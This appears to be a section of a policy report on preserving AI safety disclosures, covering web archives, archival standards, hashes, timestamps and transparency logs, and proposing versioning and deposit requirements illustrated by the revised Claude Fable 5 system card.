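Ordinary crawlers save a cited page only by chance. Zittrain and his colleagues proposed saving the page as part of writing the citation, and a lab at Harvard's law library built Perma.cc to do this. About thirty law libraries joined to store the copies, according to the launch announcement quoted in Free Government Information's *If permanence of legal thought is important to legal scholarship*.

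An author gives Perma.cc the address of a page, and the service saves the page as it is at that moment. It returns a new link, which the author prints beside the original. Readers can see the saved page and the date of the copy. The author can also check that the copy shows the right material, or upload a screenshot if the page looks different to different visitors.

If the researchers had saved the Fable 5 card while reading it and printed the link to the saved copy in Simula's article, anyone could have checked their criticism against the version they had read.

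Perma.cc's founders said in 2014 that it would send readers to the live page first and show the saved copy only when the live page no longer served the original content. That works for a dead link, but if the page has changed, the service would have to detect the change before showing the saved copy. An auditor would therefore do better to always open the saved copy.

Perma.cc saves a page only when someone chooses to cite it, so it can't recover earlier versions either. A journalist who saved the Fable 5 card on 12 June would have had a permanent copy of the rewritten text.

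Klein and colleagues recommend giving a page's original address, the date, and the address of a saved copy. They warn against replacing the original address with the archive's, because if that archive closes, the link stops working and readers no longer have the address they need to find the page in other archives. Including all three adds a line to a footnote, and system cards could do the same when they link to other documents.

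### Dependence on a few organisations

Most of the archived copies that Jones and colleagues found were in the Internet Archive, so problems there affect nearly everyone who needs an old page. In October 2024 attackers took its website offline for several days. When the Wayback Machine came back, people could at first view old copies but not save new ones. Anthropic published a major revision of its scaling policy that month, and anyone who wanted to save an independent copy on the day may have had to use another service.

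Since 2025 some news publishers and other websites have also restricted the archive's crawlers, because they worry that AI companies will take their content from its copies. Their concern is understandable, but the restrictions could considerably affect AI safety records, because much of the evidence about the original Fable 5 card and the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from journalists and bloggers. If archives can't save such articles, the evidence depends on each publisher keeping its pages online.

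Other custodians have had trouble too. WebCite, which saved pages for medical journals and other users, threatened to stop accepting new ones unless it received donations. The British Library's catalogue entry for the paper *Perma* carries a notice that the catalogue is an interim version while the library recovers from a cyber-attack.

Storing copies with several independent organisations protects against most of this. Perma.cc's founders argued for spreading its copies across libraries for the same reason, since a saved page would survive as long as any one library did. Storing multiple copies does not help with blocked or scripted pages, because no organisation gets a copy of them.

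### Government websites and the FTC's deleted posts

The documents might be safer if a government hosted them. New York could do this if its new AI office collected developers' frameworks. An agency has no product to sell and is less likely than a start-up to go bankrupt. Older studies found that pages on US government domains changed less often than commercial ones.

Governments reorganise their websites and change their minds about what to publish. Zittrain and his colleagues found that links to White House press releases from the early 2000s all led to the press office's homepage. They also cite a 2013 study in which more than half of the links to government domains such as .gov and .mil no longer worked.

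Chapekis and colleagues found that only 6% of the links on government pages were broken in 2023, but 86% of all the links on those pages led to other pages on the same site. An agency has good reason to keep those internal links working, but it doesn't maintain the links in outside documents that cite its old pages.

Material about AI can disappear after an agency's leadership changes, as it did at the FTC. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* summarises a WIRED investigation from October 2025. The agency had removed at least three posts that its staff wrote while Lina Khan was chair. It removed "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" and "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" in August, and "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", which favoured AI models that anyone can download, in September. The agency had already deleted more than 300 posts that March.

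Deleting the open-weights post was strange, because the new administration's AI plan also encouraged companies to release open models. The agency gave no explanation, and Gizmodo received only an automatic reply caused by the government shutdown. Archivists therefore can't use the new leadership's policy positions to predict which documents are at risk.

A new administration is entitled to change policy, and leaving old guidance online without comment could mislead companies about the FTC's current views. The agency had previously handled this without deleting anything. According to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*, the Biden-era leadership put warning labels on older guidance it disagreed with, so readers could still see what the agency used to say and knew not to rely on it.

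An unnamed FTC source told WIRED that the removals raised "serious compliance concerns" under two federal laws on records and open data. Even if the agency kept internal copies, which might satisfy its duty to preserve records, people following the old links would still see an error.

At least some of the text survived because other people had saved or quoted it. When Common Dreams reported the removals, it linked to a surviving copy of "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm". Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom discussed the open-weights post before the FTC's commissioners at a public meeting in August 2024. In *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC’s August Open Commission Meeting*, he quotes the post's claims that open models lower costs and improve privacy.

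Those quotations are a poor substitute for the post because they are a few phrases long and Jung altered the verb endings to fit the sentences. The written version of the remarks, published by TechFreedom (2024), is more useful because a footnote gives the post's title, its date (10 July 2024), the office that wrote it and its full address on the FTC's website. The address no longer leads to the post, but a researcher can enter it in a web archive and look for a copy from that summer.

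## Archival standards: keeping a file findable, readable and provably unchanged

A web archive may not have the page an auditor needs, because crawlers save only what they happen to visit in time. Librarians and archivists take more deliberate steps to keep a particular document, and several standards describe them.

Anthropic published the original system card for Claude Fable 5, a 319-page PDF, on 9 June 2026 and replaced it two days later. Suppose a university library had arranged to receive each of Anthropic's system cards on the day of release. The standards this hypothetical library would follow are real.

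### Depositing the card

The library would first have to agree with Anthropic on what it would receive. The usual model for this is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), defined in ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), the third edition of ISO 14721. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), an association of space agencies, wrote the standard.

OAIS divides an archive's work into three packages:

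- **Submission:** what Anthropic sends, which is the PDF and some facts about it.
- **Storage:** what the library keeps, which is the PDF and everything a later reader needs to identify, understand and check it.
- **Access:** what a reader receives on request, perhaps just the PDF and its hash.

CCSDS's *Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS)* (2020), a draft of the current edition, lists five kinds of information that the storage package needs about the file:

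| Kind of information | What the library might record for the card |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Anthropic sent the file on 9 June 2026, and the library has held it since |
| Context | Anthropic published it with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and replaced it on 11 June |
| Reference | A permanent identifier for this exact file |
| Fixity | A hash of the file, and the method that produced it |
| Access rights | Who may read the file, and whether the library may convert it to other formats |

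The library must also decide who its readers are and make sure they can understand the file without asking the experts who wrote it. A judge in 2040 may not know terms that AI researchers used in 2026, such as "steering vectors". Storing the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force on release day would help.

The draft recommends that the deposit agreement state whether the archive will also receive any documents the file links to. This would matter for Anthropic's cards, which rely on other documents such as its risk reports.

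The library may delete the card only under an approved strategy, and the draft specifies "no ad-hoc deletions". If Anthropic asked the library to remove the 9 June file because a newer one existed, the library could refuse, citing its written policy.

Some OAIS terms are easy to misread. "Open" means the committee develops the standard in open forums, so an OAIS archive can be closed to the public. A "version" is a copy that the archive has altered to preserve it, for example by converting an old PDF to a newer format. Anthropic's corrected card of 11 June would therefore be a new document with its own package.

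The standard also documents its own revisions incompletely. ISO provides no redline of the changes since 2012, explaining in the foreword that they are "too numerous to permit meaningful markup". It lists themes instead, including that "some definitions in the Glossary have been clarified". Zhu would probably code that entry as a partial announcement, since it doesn't specify which definitions changed or how.

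### Recording what happened to the file

If Anthropic disputed the library's copy in 2031, its lawyers would ask who had handled the file. PREMIS, a data dictionary maintained by the Library of Congress, gives archives a common way to record this. Version 3.0, from 2015, covers objects (such as the PDF), events, agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible for an event) and rights.

For the card, the record of events might look like this:

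| Date | Event | Agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Receipt | Deposit system | PDF arrived from Anthropic |
| 9 June 2026 | Hash calculation | Hashing program | SHA-256 hash stored |
| 11 June 2026 | Link added | Librarian | Record now points to the revised card |
| 9 July 2026 | Integrity check | Hashing program | Hash matches |
| 2038 | Format conversion | Librarian and conversion program | New copy made; original kept |

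Converting a file changes its hash, so without the entry for 2038, a reader who received the converted copy could not tell a routine conversion from tampering.

An archive should write these entries when each event happens. CCSDS's *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2024), a standard for auditing archives, requires "contemporaneous records" because records written later may be incomplete or of doubtful authenticity. PREMIS standardises the fields, but the archive still has to fill them in honestly.

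### Capturing a card that is a web page

OpenAI publishes its recent system cards as web pages, so the library would have to capture them itself. Web archives usually store captures in the WARC format, an international standard (ISO 28500) whose second edition dates from 2017.

A WARC file is a series of records. Typically, one record contains the crawler's request and another contains the server's full response, including the status code. Every record has a date, and a response record normally also has the web address and a hash. Images and scripts have their own records, and display software reassembles the page from them all when someone opens it.

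The format stores the server's response without the banner that the archive adds later. If the archive lets readers download that response, they can compute a hash that matches the original's.

WARC also has a "revisit" record, which a crawler can write when it returns to a page and finds the same content. The record takes almost no space and shows that the server sent the same file on both dates. For the GPT-5.5 card, which OpenAI updated a day after release, captures every few hours would have preserved the original and narrowed down when the text changed. The method works less well if the page's menus keep changing.

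WARC does not solve the problem of scripted pages, because the crawler still has to run the scripts first.

### Finding the right version years later

A persistent identifier is a name for a document that stays the same when the document moves, because a maintained service links the name to the document's current location. The best known is the DOI (digital object identifier), which most research articles have. If the library moved its files to a new website, it would update the address behind each DOI so that old citations still worked. Without these updates, the DOIs would eventually break like any other link.

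Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, holds documents that have several versions. For example, CoreTrustSeal (2025), an organisation that certifies archives, has deposited its latest requirements there. The page gives the publication date (20 November 2025), a version label and a hash of the PDF. Readers have to look elsewhere for the date the requirements took effect, 1 January 2026.

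Zenodo gives each version its own DOI and the whole series a separate one that leads to the newest version. A researcher who criticises the 9 June card should cite the DOI for that version, because the series DOI would soon lead readers to the rewritten text. The repository can also link the versions to each other, so that anyone who opens the old card sees that a newer one exists. Anthropic's Alignment Risk Update of 7 April includes no such notice.

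If a depositor withdraws a file, the DOI should lead to a tombstone, a permanent notice that describes the document and gives the date and reason for its withdrawal. A tombstone for version 1.2 of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework would not restore the text, but it would at least show whether Anthropic had withdrawn it on purpose.

Sometimes a researcher has only an ordinary web address and a date. Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson (2013), in *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States*, describe the Memento protocol, also known as RFC 7089, for this situation. To find the Fable 5 card as of 10 June 2026, a researcher's software would do the following:

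1. It requests Anthropic's landing page for the card and includes the date it wants.
2. Anthropic's server, if it supports Memento, points to a "TimeGate", a service that knows about older copies. Otherwise the software can ask a web archive's TimeGate directly.
3. The TimeGate chooses a copy and returns its address.
4. The software opens that copy, which comes with the date of the saved state.

By attaching this date to a copy, a server's operator commits to keeping the copy's content unchanged from then on. Researchers can also request a "TimeMap", a list of all the copies the server has on record.

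The researcher should always check the date of the copy, because the protocol lets each server choose which copy fits best, and many choose the one nearest in date. If an archive had saved the card only on 12 and 20 June, a request for 10 June would probably return the 12 June copy, with the visible safeguard instead of the silent one.

Memento might also help readers find earlier versions of Anthropic's cards despite their long file names. The landing page redirects readers to the current PDF, and an archive can save that redirect. A redirect saved on 9 or 10 June would show the address of the original file, which Anthropic may still have online.

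Van de Sompel and colleagues published the Memento protocol as an informational document rather than an official internet standard, but the Internet Archive and other web archives support it. A developer that hosts its own old versions could support it too. According to Memento's guide for such sites, even adding only the dates and links "can go a long way".

### Keeping several copies

A failed disk or a careless administrator could still destroy the library's well-described, findable file. To prevent such losses, Stanford University's libraries began developing a system called LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") in 1999. Each participating library keeps its own copy, and the libraries' computers regularly check their copies against one another.

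One library's computer starts a check by sending the others a random number. Each one hashes that number together with its own copy of the file and returns the result. If nearly all the results agree with the first library's copy, that copy is probably sound. If nearly all disagree, the computer fetches a replacement from another library. If the results are split, it alerts a person.

The random number prevents a computer that has lost the file from repeating an old hash. To alter the card unnoticed, someone would have to change most of the copies at about the same time, in libraries with different owners and administrators.

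Regular checks are as important as the number of copies. Suppose three libraries each have a 2% chance per year of losing their copy, independently of one another:

- **No checks for ten years:** each copy is lost with probability 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18.3%, so all three are lost with probability 0.183^3 ≈ 0.6%.
- **A check and repair every year:** the file is lost only if all three copies fail in the same year, so the probability over ten years is about 10 × 0.02^3 = 0.008%.

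Yearly repairs make total loss about 76 times less likely, but both figures assume that failures are independent. CCSDS warns about events that damage several copies at once, such as an operator repeating the same mistake on each one. It therefore recommends that the copies differ in hardware, software and procedures, and that archives avoid major upgrades to all of them at once. Keeping three copies in three countries also gives some protection against a court order or a change of government in one of them.

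CCSDS also suggests storing hashes apart from the files. If both are in the same place, an intruder who alters a file can replace its hash too, and the next check will still pass.

CLOCKSS, an archive run by libraries and academic publishers, uses the LOCKSS software. The archive keeps articles closed to readers but opens them to everyone if no publisher still offers them. A similar arrangement might suit AI developers that worry about outdated copies circulating, since a library could keep its copy closed until the developer took the original down.

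CLOCKSS's *Mandatory Responsibilities* quotes the duties of an archive from an older edition of the OAIS standard. The wording and section number differ from those in the 2020 draft, so someone checking CLOCKSS's compliance has to know which edition the document quotes.

### Auditing the archive

Anthropic might reasonably want evidence that the library could look after its files. The most demanding test is an audit under ISO 16363, whose second edition dates from March 2025 and contains the text of CCSDS's audit standard.

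The standard requires a formal plan for handing the collection to another custodian if the archive closes. Archives must also monitor the integrity of their files, track every copy, and show that no single person can alter or delete a file outside an approved policy. The last requirement would have been useful for Anthropic's compliance portal, where nobody outside the company knows who removed the earlier versions or why.

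Very few archives have passed the audit. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) passed in December 2018 for its online library of federal documents, becoming the second organisation in the world to do so, according to GPO's *Digital Preservation*. *Certified clients*, a 2020 list from PTAB, which certified GPO, includes only one other organisation, an arts centre in New Delhi whose certificate is marked as withdrawn.

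GPO's own pages give different counts of certified organisations. *Trusted Digital Repository Audit and Certification* (2021), updated in July 2024, describes GPO as the only one as of February that year, while an undated GPO announcement counts two. Either way, a law that accepted only archives with this certificate would leave developers with almost no choice of archive. *A Decade of Trustworthy Digital Repository Certification*, a paper about GPO's experience, also mentions a lack of accredited bodies to carry out the audits.

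CoreTrustSeal offers a more common certificate, with 16 mandatory and equally weighted requirements. Dolinar (2025) reports in a workshop presentation that 263 repositories had earned the certificate, but only 133 held a valid one in November 2025. About 50 earn or renew it each year. A developer choosing an archive should check that its certificate is current.

Certification is evidence of good procedures, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular file is intact. An auditor who receives the Fable 5 card from a certified library should still check its hash.

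### What a hash proves, and what a timestamp adds

Suppose that in 2031 the library supplies a PDF with 9 June 2026 on the cover, which could be any of the three versions of the card. If its SHA-256 hash matches the one the library recorded at deposit, it is almost certainly the same file.

The match does not show when the library hashed the card. Someone who altered the card in 2030 could hash the altered file and write "9 June 2026" beside the result. A hash depends only on the file's contents, so it does not show when it was computed.

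Some hash methods have also become unsafe. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI created two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest publisher could prepare two such files, publish one and later substitute the other.

The 40-character name of the Fable 5 card may be a SHA-1 hash. If so, it would be good evidence against an outsider's forgery, because making a file that matches an existing file's hash is much harder than making two new files with the same hash. It would be weaker evidence in a dispute with Anthropic, which created the file and could have made such a pair. Zenodo displays MD5 hashes, which are even weaker. SHA-256 has no publicly known weakness of this kind, so it is a better choice for new records.

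A trusted timestamp supplies the missing date. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes the procedure:

1. The library computes the hash of the card and sends it to a timestamping service. The file itself stays in the library.
2. The service adds the current time and signs the hash and time together with its private key.
3. The library stores the signed result, called a token, with the card.
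4. In 2031 an auditor computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the token, and uses the service's public key to check the signature.

If everything matches, the file existed no later than the time in the token. Faking an earlier date would require the service's cooperation or its private key, so the service should be independent of both the library and Anthropic. In the European Union, courts presume that a timestamp from an officially qualified provider is accurate.

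A timestamp token can't show that Anthropic had published the file by the token's date. The company could timestamp two drafts, one giving the risk as "low" and the other as "very low", keep both private, and later produce whichever looked better. A timestamp made in 2031 proves only that the file existed by then, so somebody has to request one on release day.

Signatures also become less secure over time. Before the service's signing method becomes unsafe, the archive should obtain a new timestamp that covers both the file and the old token. Each renewal extends how long the evidence of the original date remains valid.

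### A public log that can only grow

A transparency log deals with the problem of the two private drafts by making every entry public. The operator can only add entries, and outsiders can detect any deletion or alteration.

The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after attackers broke into DigiNotar in 2011. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the files browsers use to check that a website is genuine, and the attackers obtained false ones for Google and other sites. Companies that issue certificates now submit them to public logs, where website owners can look for any they did not request.

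The same design would work for system cards. Suppose a log contains eight documents, D1 to D8, and D3 is the original Fable 5 card. The operator hashes each document, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, until only one hash is left:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Documents | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 |
| Groups of four | H1234, H5678 |
| Root | H12345678 |

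H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together, H1234 is the hash of H12 and H34, and so on. The root depends on every document, so changing one comma in D3 would change H3, H34, H1234 and the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it with the number of documents.

To prove that the log includes D3, the operator supplies three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. An auditor who has the card can do the rest:

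1. Hash the card to get H3.
2. Hash H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Hash H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 with H5678, and compare the result with the published root.

If the results match, the card is in the log, and the auditor has confirmed this without seeing the other seven documents. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of documents the log can hold. For a log of a million documents, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or only 640 bytes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

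The log also needs to show that it has not dropped anything. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six documents. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56. When the log has grown to eight documents, the operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78 as a consistency proof. The auditor makes two calculations:

- **Old root:** hash H1234 with H56, and compare the result with the saved root.
- **New root:** hash H56 with H78 to get H5678, then hash H1234 with H5678, and compare the result with the new published root.

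If both match, the first six documents are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had deleted D3 before adding the last documents, H1234 would be different in the new tree. The old value of H1234 would reproduce only the saved root, and the new value would reproduce only the new root. No proof could pass both checks unless the operator could break the hash method.

This works only if somebody outside the company saved the earlier root. A root takes up very little space, so a journalist could save one every day without storing any system cards.

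A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing regulators one that contains the original card and the public another that doesn't. Each log could pass every consistency check by itself. Outsiders can catch this by comparing the roots they received. Two different roots for the same number of documents prove cheating, because the operator signed both.

Printing a value is one old way to make sure everyone sees the same one. In 1995 the timestamping company Surety began publishing a hash of its records in the classified section of the New York Times. Anyone who wanted to change the records secretly would have had to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

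A log that contains only hashes works best alongside an archive, because it can't preserve the text. If every copy of the original card disappeared, the log would still show that the document had existed, but nobody could read it. Keeping only hashes does let the log operator avoid storing sensitive or copyrighted material.

A log of safety disclosures would also need to last for decades, whereas operators retire Certificate Transparency logs after the certificates in them expire, usually within a few years.

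### Brokers' records and company filings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers, under Rule 17a-4, to keep certain business records for set periods, usually three or six years. From 1997, brokers that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase.

Brokers had complained that the SEC's old rule was outdated, and some ran separate storage systems just to comply with it. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. A broker may now use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete audit trail. The trail must record every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The broker must also be able to re-create the original record.

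The last condition requires much more than AI developers do in their changelogs. To meet it, Anthropic would have to be able to restore, word for word, the footnote about alignment it removed from the Fable 5 card.

Unerasable storage is easier to trust because it does not depend on an accurate log of changes. An audit trail is more practical for documents that people edit often, but an administrator with enough access might be able to alter both the record and the trail. Sending the trail's hashes to an outside log would reduce that risk. With either method, the records are for regulators, and the public has no right to read them.

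The SEC's EDGAR database is a better model for public documents. Companies use it to file annual reports and other disclosures, which anyone can read online. If a company corrects its annual report (Form 10-K), it files an amendment (Form 10-K/A). The original stays in the database, and each filing has its own number and date.

An amendment to an SEC filing must contain the full text of every item it changes, so a reader can compare the old and new wording without relying on the company's summary. The original is not marked as amended, but both appear in the company's list of filings. The SEC can remove filings in limited cases, for example if someone submitted one without authorisation.

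| Arrangement | What happens to the old text | Who holds it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unerasable storage under Rule 17a-4 | It stays as written | The broker | Regulators |
| Audit trail under Rule 17a-4 | The broker may change it but must be able to restore it | The broker | Regulators |
| EDGAR | It stays beside the amendment | The SEC | Everyone |
| Anthropic's system cards | It stays at its own address unless Anthropic deletes it | Anthropic | Anyone who has the address |

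EDGAR also shows that companies can tolerate a permanent public record of their corrections. Thousands of companies file amendments, many of which fix a missing signature or attachment, and investors don't treat each one as a scandal.

### Who has to deposit, and who checks the truth

A document can meet all of these standards and still contain errors. CCSDS's OAIS draft defines "authenticity" as the degree to which a person regards an object as what it is supposed to be. The original system card for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore authentic, even though it mistakenly includes a quotation from an older model. An archive should keep that version, because someone may need to know what readers were told before Anthropic corrected it.

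An archive can't add missing facts either, such as the name of the snapshot that OpenAI tested for the GPT-5 card.

The standards also leave open whether anyone has to deposit a document. Under OAIS, a deposit agreement can reflect a legal duty or a voluntary offer, and the archive's obligations begin only after it accepts the file. Anthropic could decline to send the library its cards without violating any archival standard.

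Unerasable storage protects only the records that reach it, and some may not, even when the law requires a firm to keep them. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million after admitting that employees had discussed business on WhatsApp and personal email accounts and that the firm had not kept those messages.

Browsers largely solved this problem for Certificate Transparency. Chrome and Safari reject new public certificates without proof that they were submitted to approved logs, so website owners have a strong reason to use logged certificates. Nothing similar stops a developer from releasing an AI model whose system card is in no log or archive.

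## Proposed requirements for preserving AI safety disclosures

Archivists know how to keep a system card intact for decades, but developers have no duty to give them one. A preservation rule would therefore have to cover what developers publish and deposit, as well as how archives maintain it. The table lists what went wrong in the main cases so far and how well people repaired it.

| Case | Failure | Remedy tried | How well it worked |
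|---|---|---|---|
| Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Missing at launch | Reporters asked for it | Google published it later, but the length of the delay is hard to establish |
| Results of US clinical trials | Missing | Legal deadlines, public trackers, warning letters | The missing share fell from 36% in 2019 to perhaps 22% in 2026, partly because late sponsors had more time |
| Three versions of Anthropic's compliance framework | Lost | Changelog | Readers have Anthropic's description of the changes but cannot check it |
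| FTC posts on AI | Lost | Other people's copies and quotations | At least one post survived as a copy |
| Fable 5 card of 9 June | Replaced | Changelog and bloggers' quotations | Well for the controversial passage, badly for a deleted footnote |
| Meta's framework, version 1.1 | Replaced under the same label | Internet Archive captures | Researchers recovered both texts |
| False website certificates | Unproven | Public logs, which browsers enforce | Website owners can find certificates they did not request |
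| OpenAI's GPT-5 card | Not tied to a model | Separate pages for software developers | A strong inference for one model and a weak one for the other |
| Models on Replicate | Not tied to a model | A hash for every version | Exact, except for the "official" models |

In these cases, complete copies held by outsiders worked better than the publisher's own account of what had changed. Most of the cases became known because something went wrong, so they are good evidence of how disclosures fail but not of how often they fail.

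### Ten requirements and their tests

Some of the requirements below rest on direct evidence from AI, some on experience in other fields, and some mainly on judgement. An outsider could run all of the tests without the developer's help.

| Requirement | Test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent identifier for every version | Find two files that differ in any way and check that their identifiers differ too | Evidence from AI |
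| No overwriting | Download a file before and after a revision, from the same address, and compare the hashes | Evidence from AI |
| A public index of all versions | Give someone only a model's name and a date, and see whether they find the right file | Evidence from AI |
| A hash and an independent timestamp on release day | Recompute the hash, then check the timestamp's date and signature | Evidence from other fields |
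| The model snapshot and framework version named in each card | Look up the snapshot in the API documentation and the framework in the index | Evidence from AI |
| A list of every material change, plus a redline | Read the redline and look for a material change that is not on the list | Evidence from AI |
| Deposit with at least two archives the developer does not control | Request the file from each and compare the hashes | Evidence for outside copies; the number is a judgement |
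| A tombstone for anything withdrawn | Open the identifier of a withdrawn document | Mostly judgement |
| A stated retention period | Request the oldest document that the period covers | Judgement |
| A register of disclosures due, with dates | List recent model releases from news reports and look for each one | Evidence from medicine |

**Identifiers.** Companies understandably tend to reissue a file under its old label when they are only fixing a small error. Among the nine replaced files that Zhu found, Microsoft's fixed garbled text such as "lor" for "low or", and one from Magic, an AI start-up, changed the benchmark scores behind one of its thresholds. Zhu coded both changes as immaterial. But Meta also kept the old label when it narrowed its framework's scope. If only material changes required a new identifier, the company would decide which changes were material, so it is simpler to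 require one for every changed file.

**New versions must not overwrite old ones.** A new identifier is of little use if the old file is gone. Anthropic left both versions of its Alignment Risk Update online, which is the only reason readers can see that it softened its outlook more than the changelog suggests.

**Index.** Zhu's collection, which lists every document in one table, is a good model, but an index should also account for any version number the developer skipped. Sidhpurwala and colleagues' sample changelog for an imaginary health chatbot goes straight from version 1.0 to 1.2, so a reader can't tell whether version 1.1 was withdrawn, internal or never written.

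**Hash and timestamp.** None of the AI cases has yet depended on whether a copy was genuine, so the support for this requirement comes from finance and web security. The timestamp should use universal time. Goldman reported Anthropic's apology over Fable 5 on the day after release, a Wednesday, but The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) dates it to Thursday. Both dates may be right, since Wednesday evening in California is Thursday morning in Pakistan, where the newspaper is based.

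**Snapshot and framework version.** Anthropic names its two safety policies in the summary of the Fable 5 card but doesn't give their version numbers. This could matter a good deal because, according to the changelog Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised the compliance framework's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 8 June, the day before the card came out. Anthropic concludes in the card that the model does not cross the threshold for such weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

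An auditor would want to know which wording the assessors used. Nothing suggests that the revision changed the result, and the assessors may have relied on the scaling policy's own definition. The new wording is probably still in version 2 of the compliance framework, whose changelog lists no further change to that threshold. Anthropic has withdrawn the version that contained the old wording, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

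Abraham and Bucknall point out that naming a snapshot does not guarantee that it stays deployed, so the index should also record the dates when the developer started and stopped deploying each one.

California already requires developers to justify material changes to a framework, but there is no sign that this has made revisions clearer. In Zhu's study, developers failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are far too few to measure the law's effect. Removed commitments were especially easy to miss because developers did not clearly announce 23 of the 31. A list of changes, checked against a redline, would expose these removals.

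**Outside archives.** Zhu's study depended partly on the Internet Archive, which shows the value of an outside copy. A second archive would help if the first went offline, ran short of money or came under legal pressure. Two archives with different funders, preferably in different countries, seem a reasonable minimum.

**Tombstones and retention.** A tombstone lets readers tell a withdrawn document from one that has moved. Current rules require retention for five to ten years. Published documents should be kept indefinitely, because storing them costs almost nothing. A sensible period for redacted passages and test records would be as long as the developer offers the model, plus ten years. This combines the starting point in New York's repealed rule with the length in the EU's code. If a model were retired in 2030, its redacted passages and test records would be kept until 2040.

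**Register.** In clinical trials, a due date makes a missing document visible, but visibility alone does not get every document published. The register could also hold a sealed list of planned tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors specify their questions, measurements and success criteria before they know the results.

### The index entry for the Fable 5 card

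If these requirements had applied in June 2026, a reader looking up the card would have found an entry like the one below. Square brackets mark details that only Anthropic, a timestamping service or an archive could have supplied.

- **Document:** system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, [series identifier]
- **Due:** 9 June 2026, the day of release; received on time
- **Model snapshots:** [exact name of each, with dates in service]
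- **Frameworks in force at release:** Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3; Frontier Compliance Framework 1.2 [withdrawn; link to tombstone]
- **Copies held by:** [first archive] and [second archive]

| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 9 June 2026, [time] | 11 June 2026, [time] | 25 June 2026, [time] |
| Date on the cover | 9 June | 9 June | 9 June |
| Identifier | [series identifier].1 | [series identifier].2 | [series identifier].3 |
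| SHA-256 hash | [hash 1] | [hash 2] | [hash 3] |
| Independent timestamp | [token 1] | [token 2] | [token 3] |
| Safeguard on building frontier models | Silent | Visible, from [date] | Visible |
| Material changes | None; first version | Safeguard description rewritten; traffic estimate removed; footnote on alignment removed; model name corrected on figures | Alignment risk in the summary changed from "low" to "very low"; description of BenchCAD corrected |
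| Redline | None | Against the first version | Against the second version |
| Status | Replaced on 11 June | Replaced on 25 June | Newest of the three |

The entry would remove the ambiguity in "the system card of 9 June", because a citation could give the identifier instead of the cover date. It would also record when the silent safeguard stopped running, which Anthropic left out of the card's changelog, and the removal of the traffic estimate, which a reader could otherwise discover only by comparing the files.

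The 11 June revision shows why the redline needs a list beside it. Besides deleting the footnote, Anthropic changed "behaviour" to "behavior" and standardised the formatting throughout the 319-page card. In a redline, the deletion would be one mark among what may be hundreds of spelling corrections. Anthropic could have published the spelling changes as a separate version, or let readers hide them in the redline.

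Someone still has to decide which changes are material. Zhu's definition was designed for commitments in frameworks, so it doesn't quite fit a report of test results. For a system card, a change could count as material if it alters a result, a risk rating, the description of a test or safeguard, or the model any of these applies to. By that standard the corrected figure labels are material, even though Anthropic was only fixing a mistake. Readers may disagree about borderline cases, but a redline would at least show them what changed.

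People who saved the card in June could still supply some of the missing information. For example, hashing Bike4Mind's private copy would show which of the three versions it was, if someone had the other hashes for comparison.

### What existing proposals already contain

Several researchers have proposed better documentation for AI systems, mostly to help people choosing or using a model now. Their proposals also cover a fair amount of what a later auditor would need.

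Sidhpurwala and colleagues come closest with their Hazard-Aware System Card. Each time a developer built a new version of the system, software would generate a card, sign it and label it with the release. Its changelog would name the affected sections. In the chatbot example, however, the changelog links to an incident report that only the company can open, so an auditor could not read it.

In the *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues score documentation out of 100, giving two points for the model's version, one for its version history and half a point for its release date. A developer could omit all three and still score 96.5. The low weight makes sense for a framework focused on safety results, but a high score is weak evidence that anyone could later match the documentation to a model.

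Chae and colleagues provide a safety card template for open-weight models, with fields for the card's version, release date and date of last update. It also includes a notice that the safety findings apply only to one release and checkpoint (a saved state of the model). Each new "last updated" date replaces the previous one, so the template would work much better alongside an index.

Brundage and colleagues discuss audits by independent experts who can see confidential material. They want each finding to specify the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on, and to expire when these change materially.

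| Requirement | Hazard-Aware System Card | AI Transparency Atlas | Safety card template | Frontier AI auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Version number and release label | For the model only | Card version number | – |
| Index of versions | Version history in the card | Points for the model's version history | – | Public tracker of current policies and recent audits |
| Proof that the file is genuine | Digital signature | – | Signature left to future work | – |
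| Exact model | Versions of the model and its guardrails | Model version | Model version and checkpoint | Version, safeguards and deployment route |
| List of changes | Changelog | – | Required of people who modify the model | Developer alerts auditors to coming changes |
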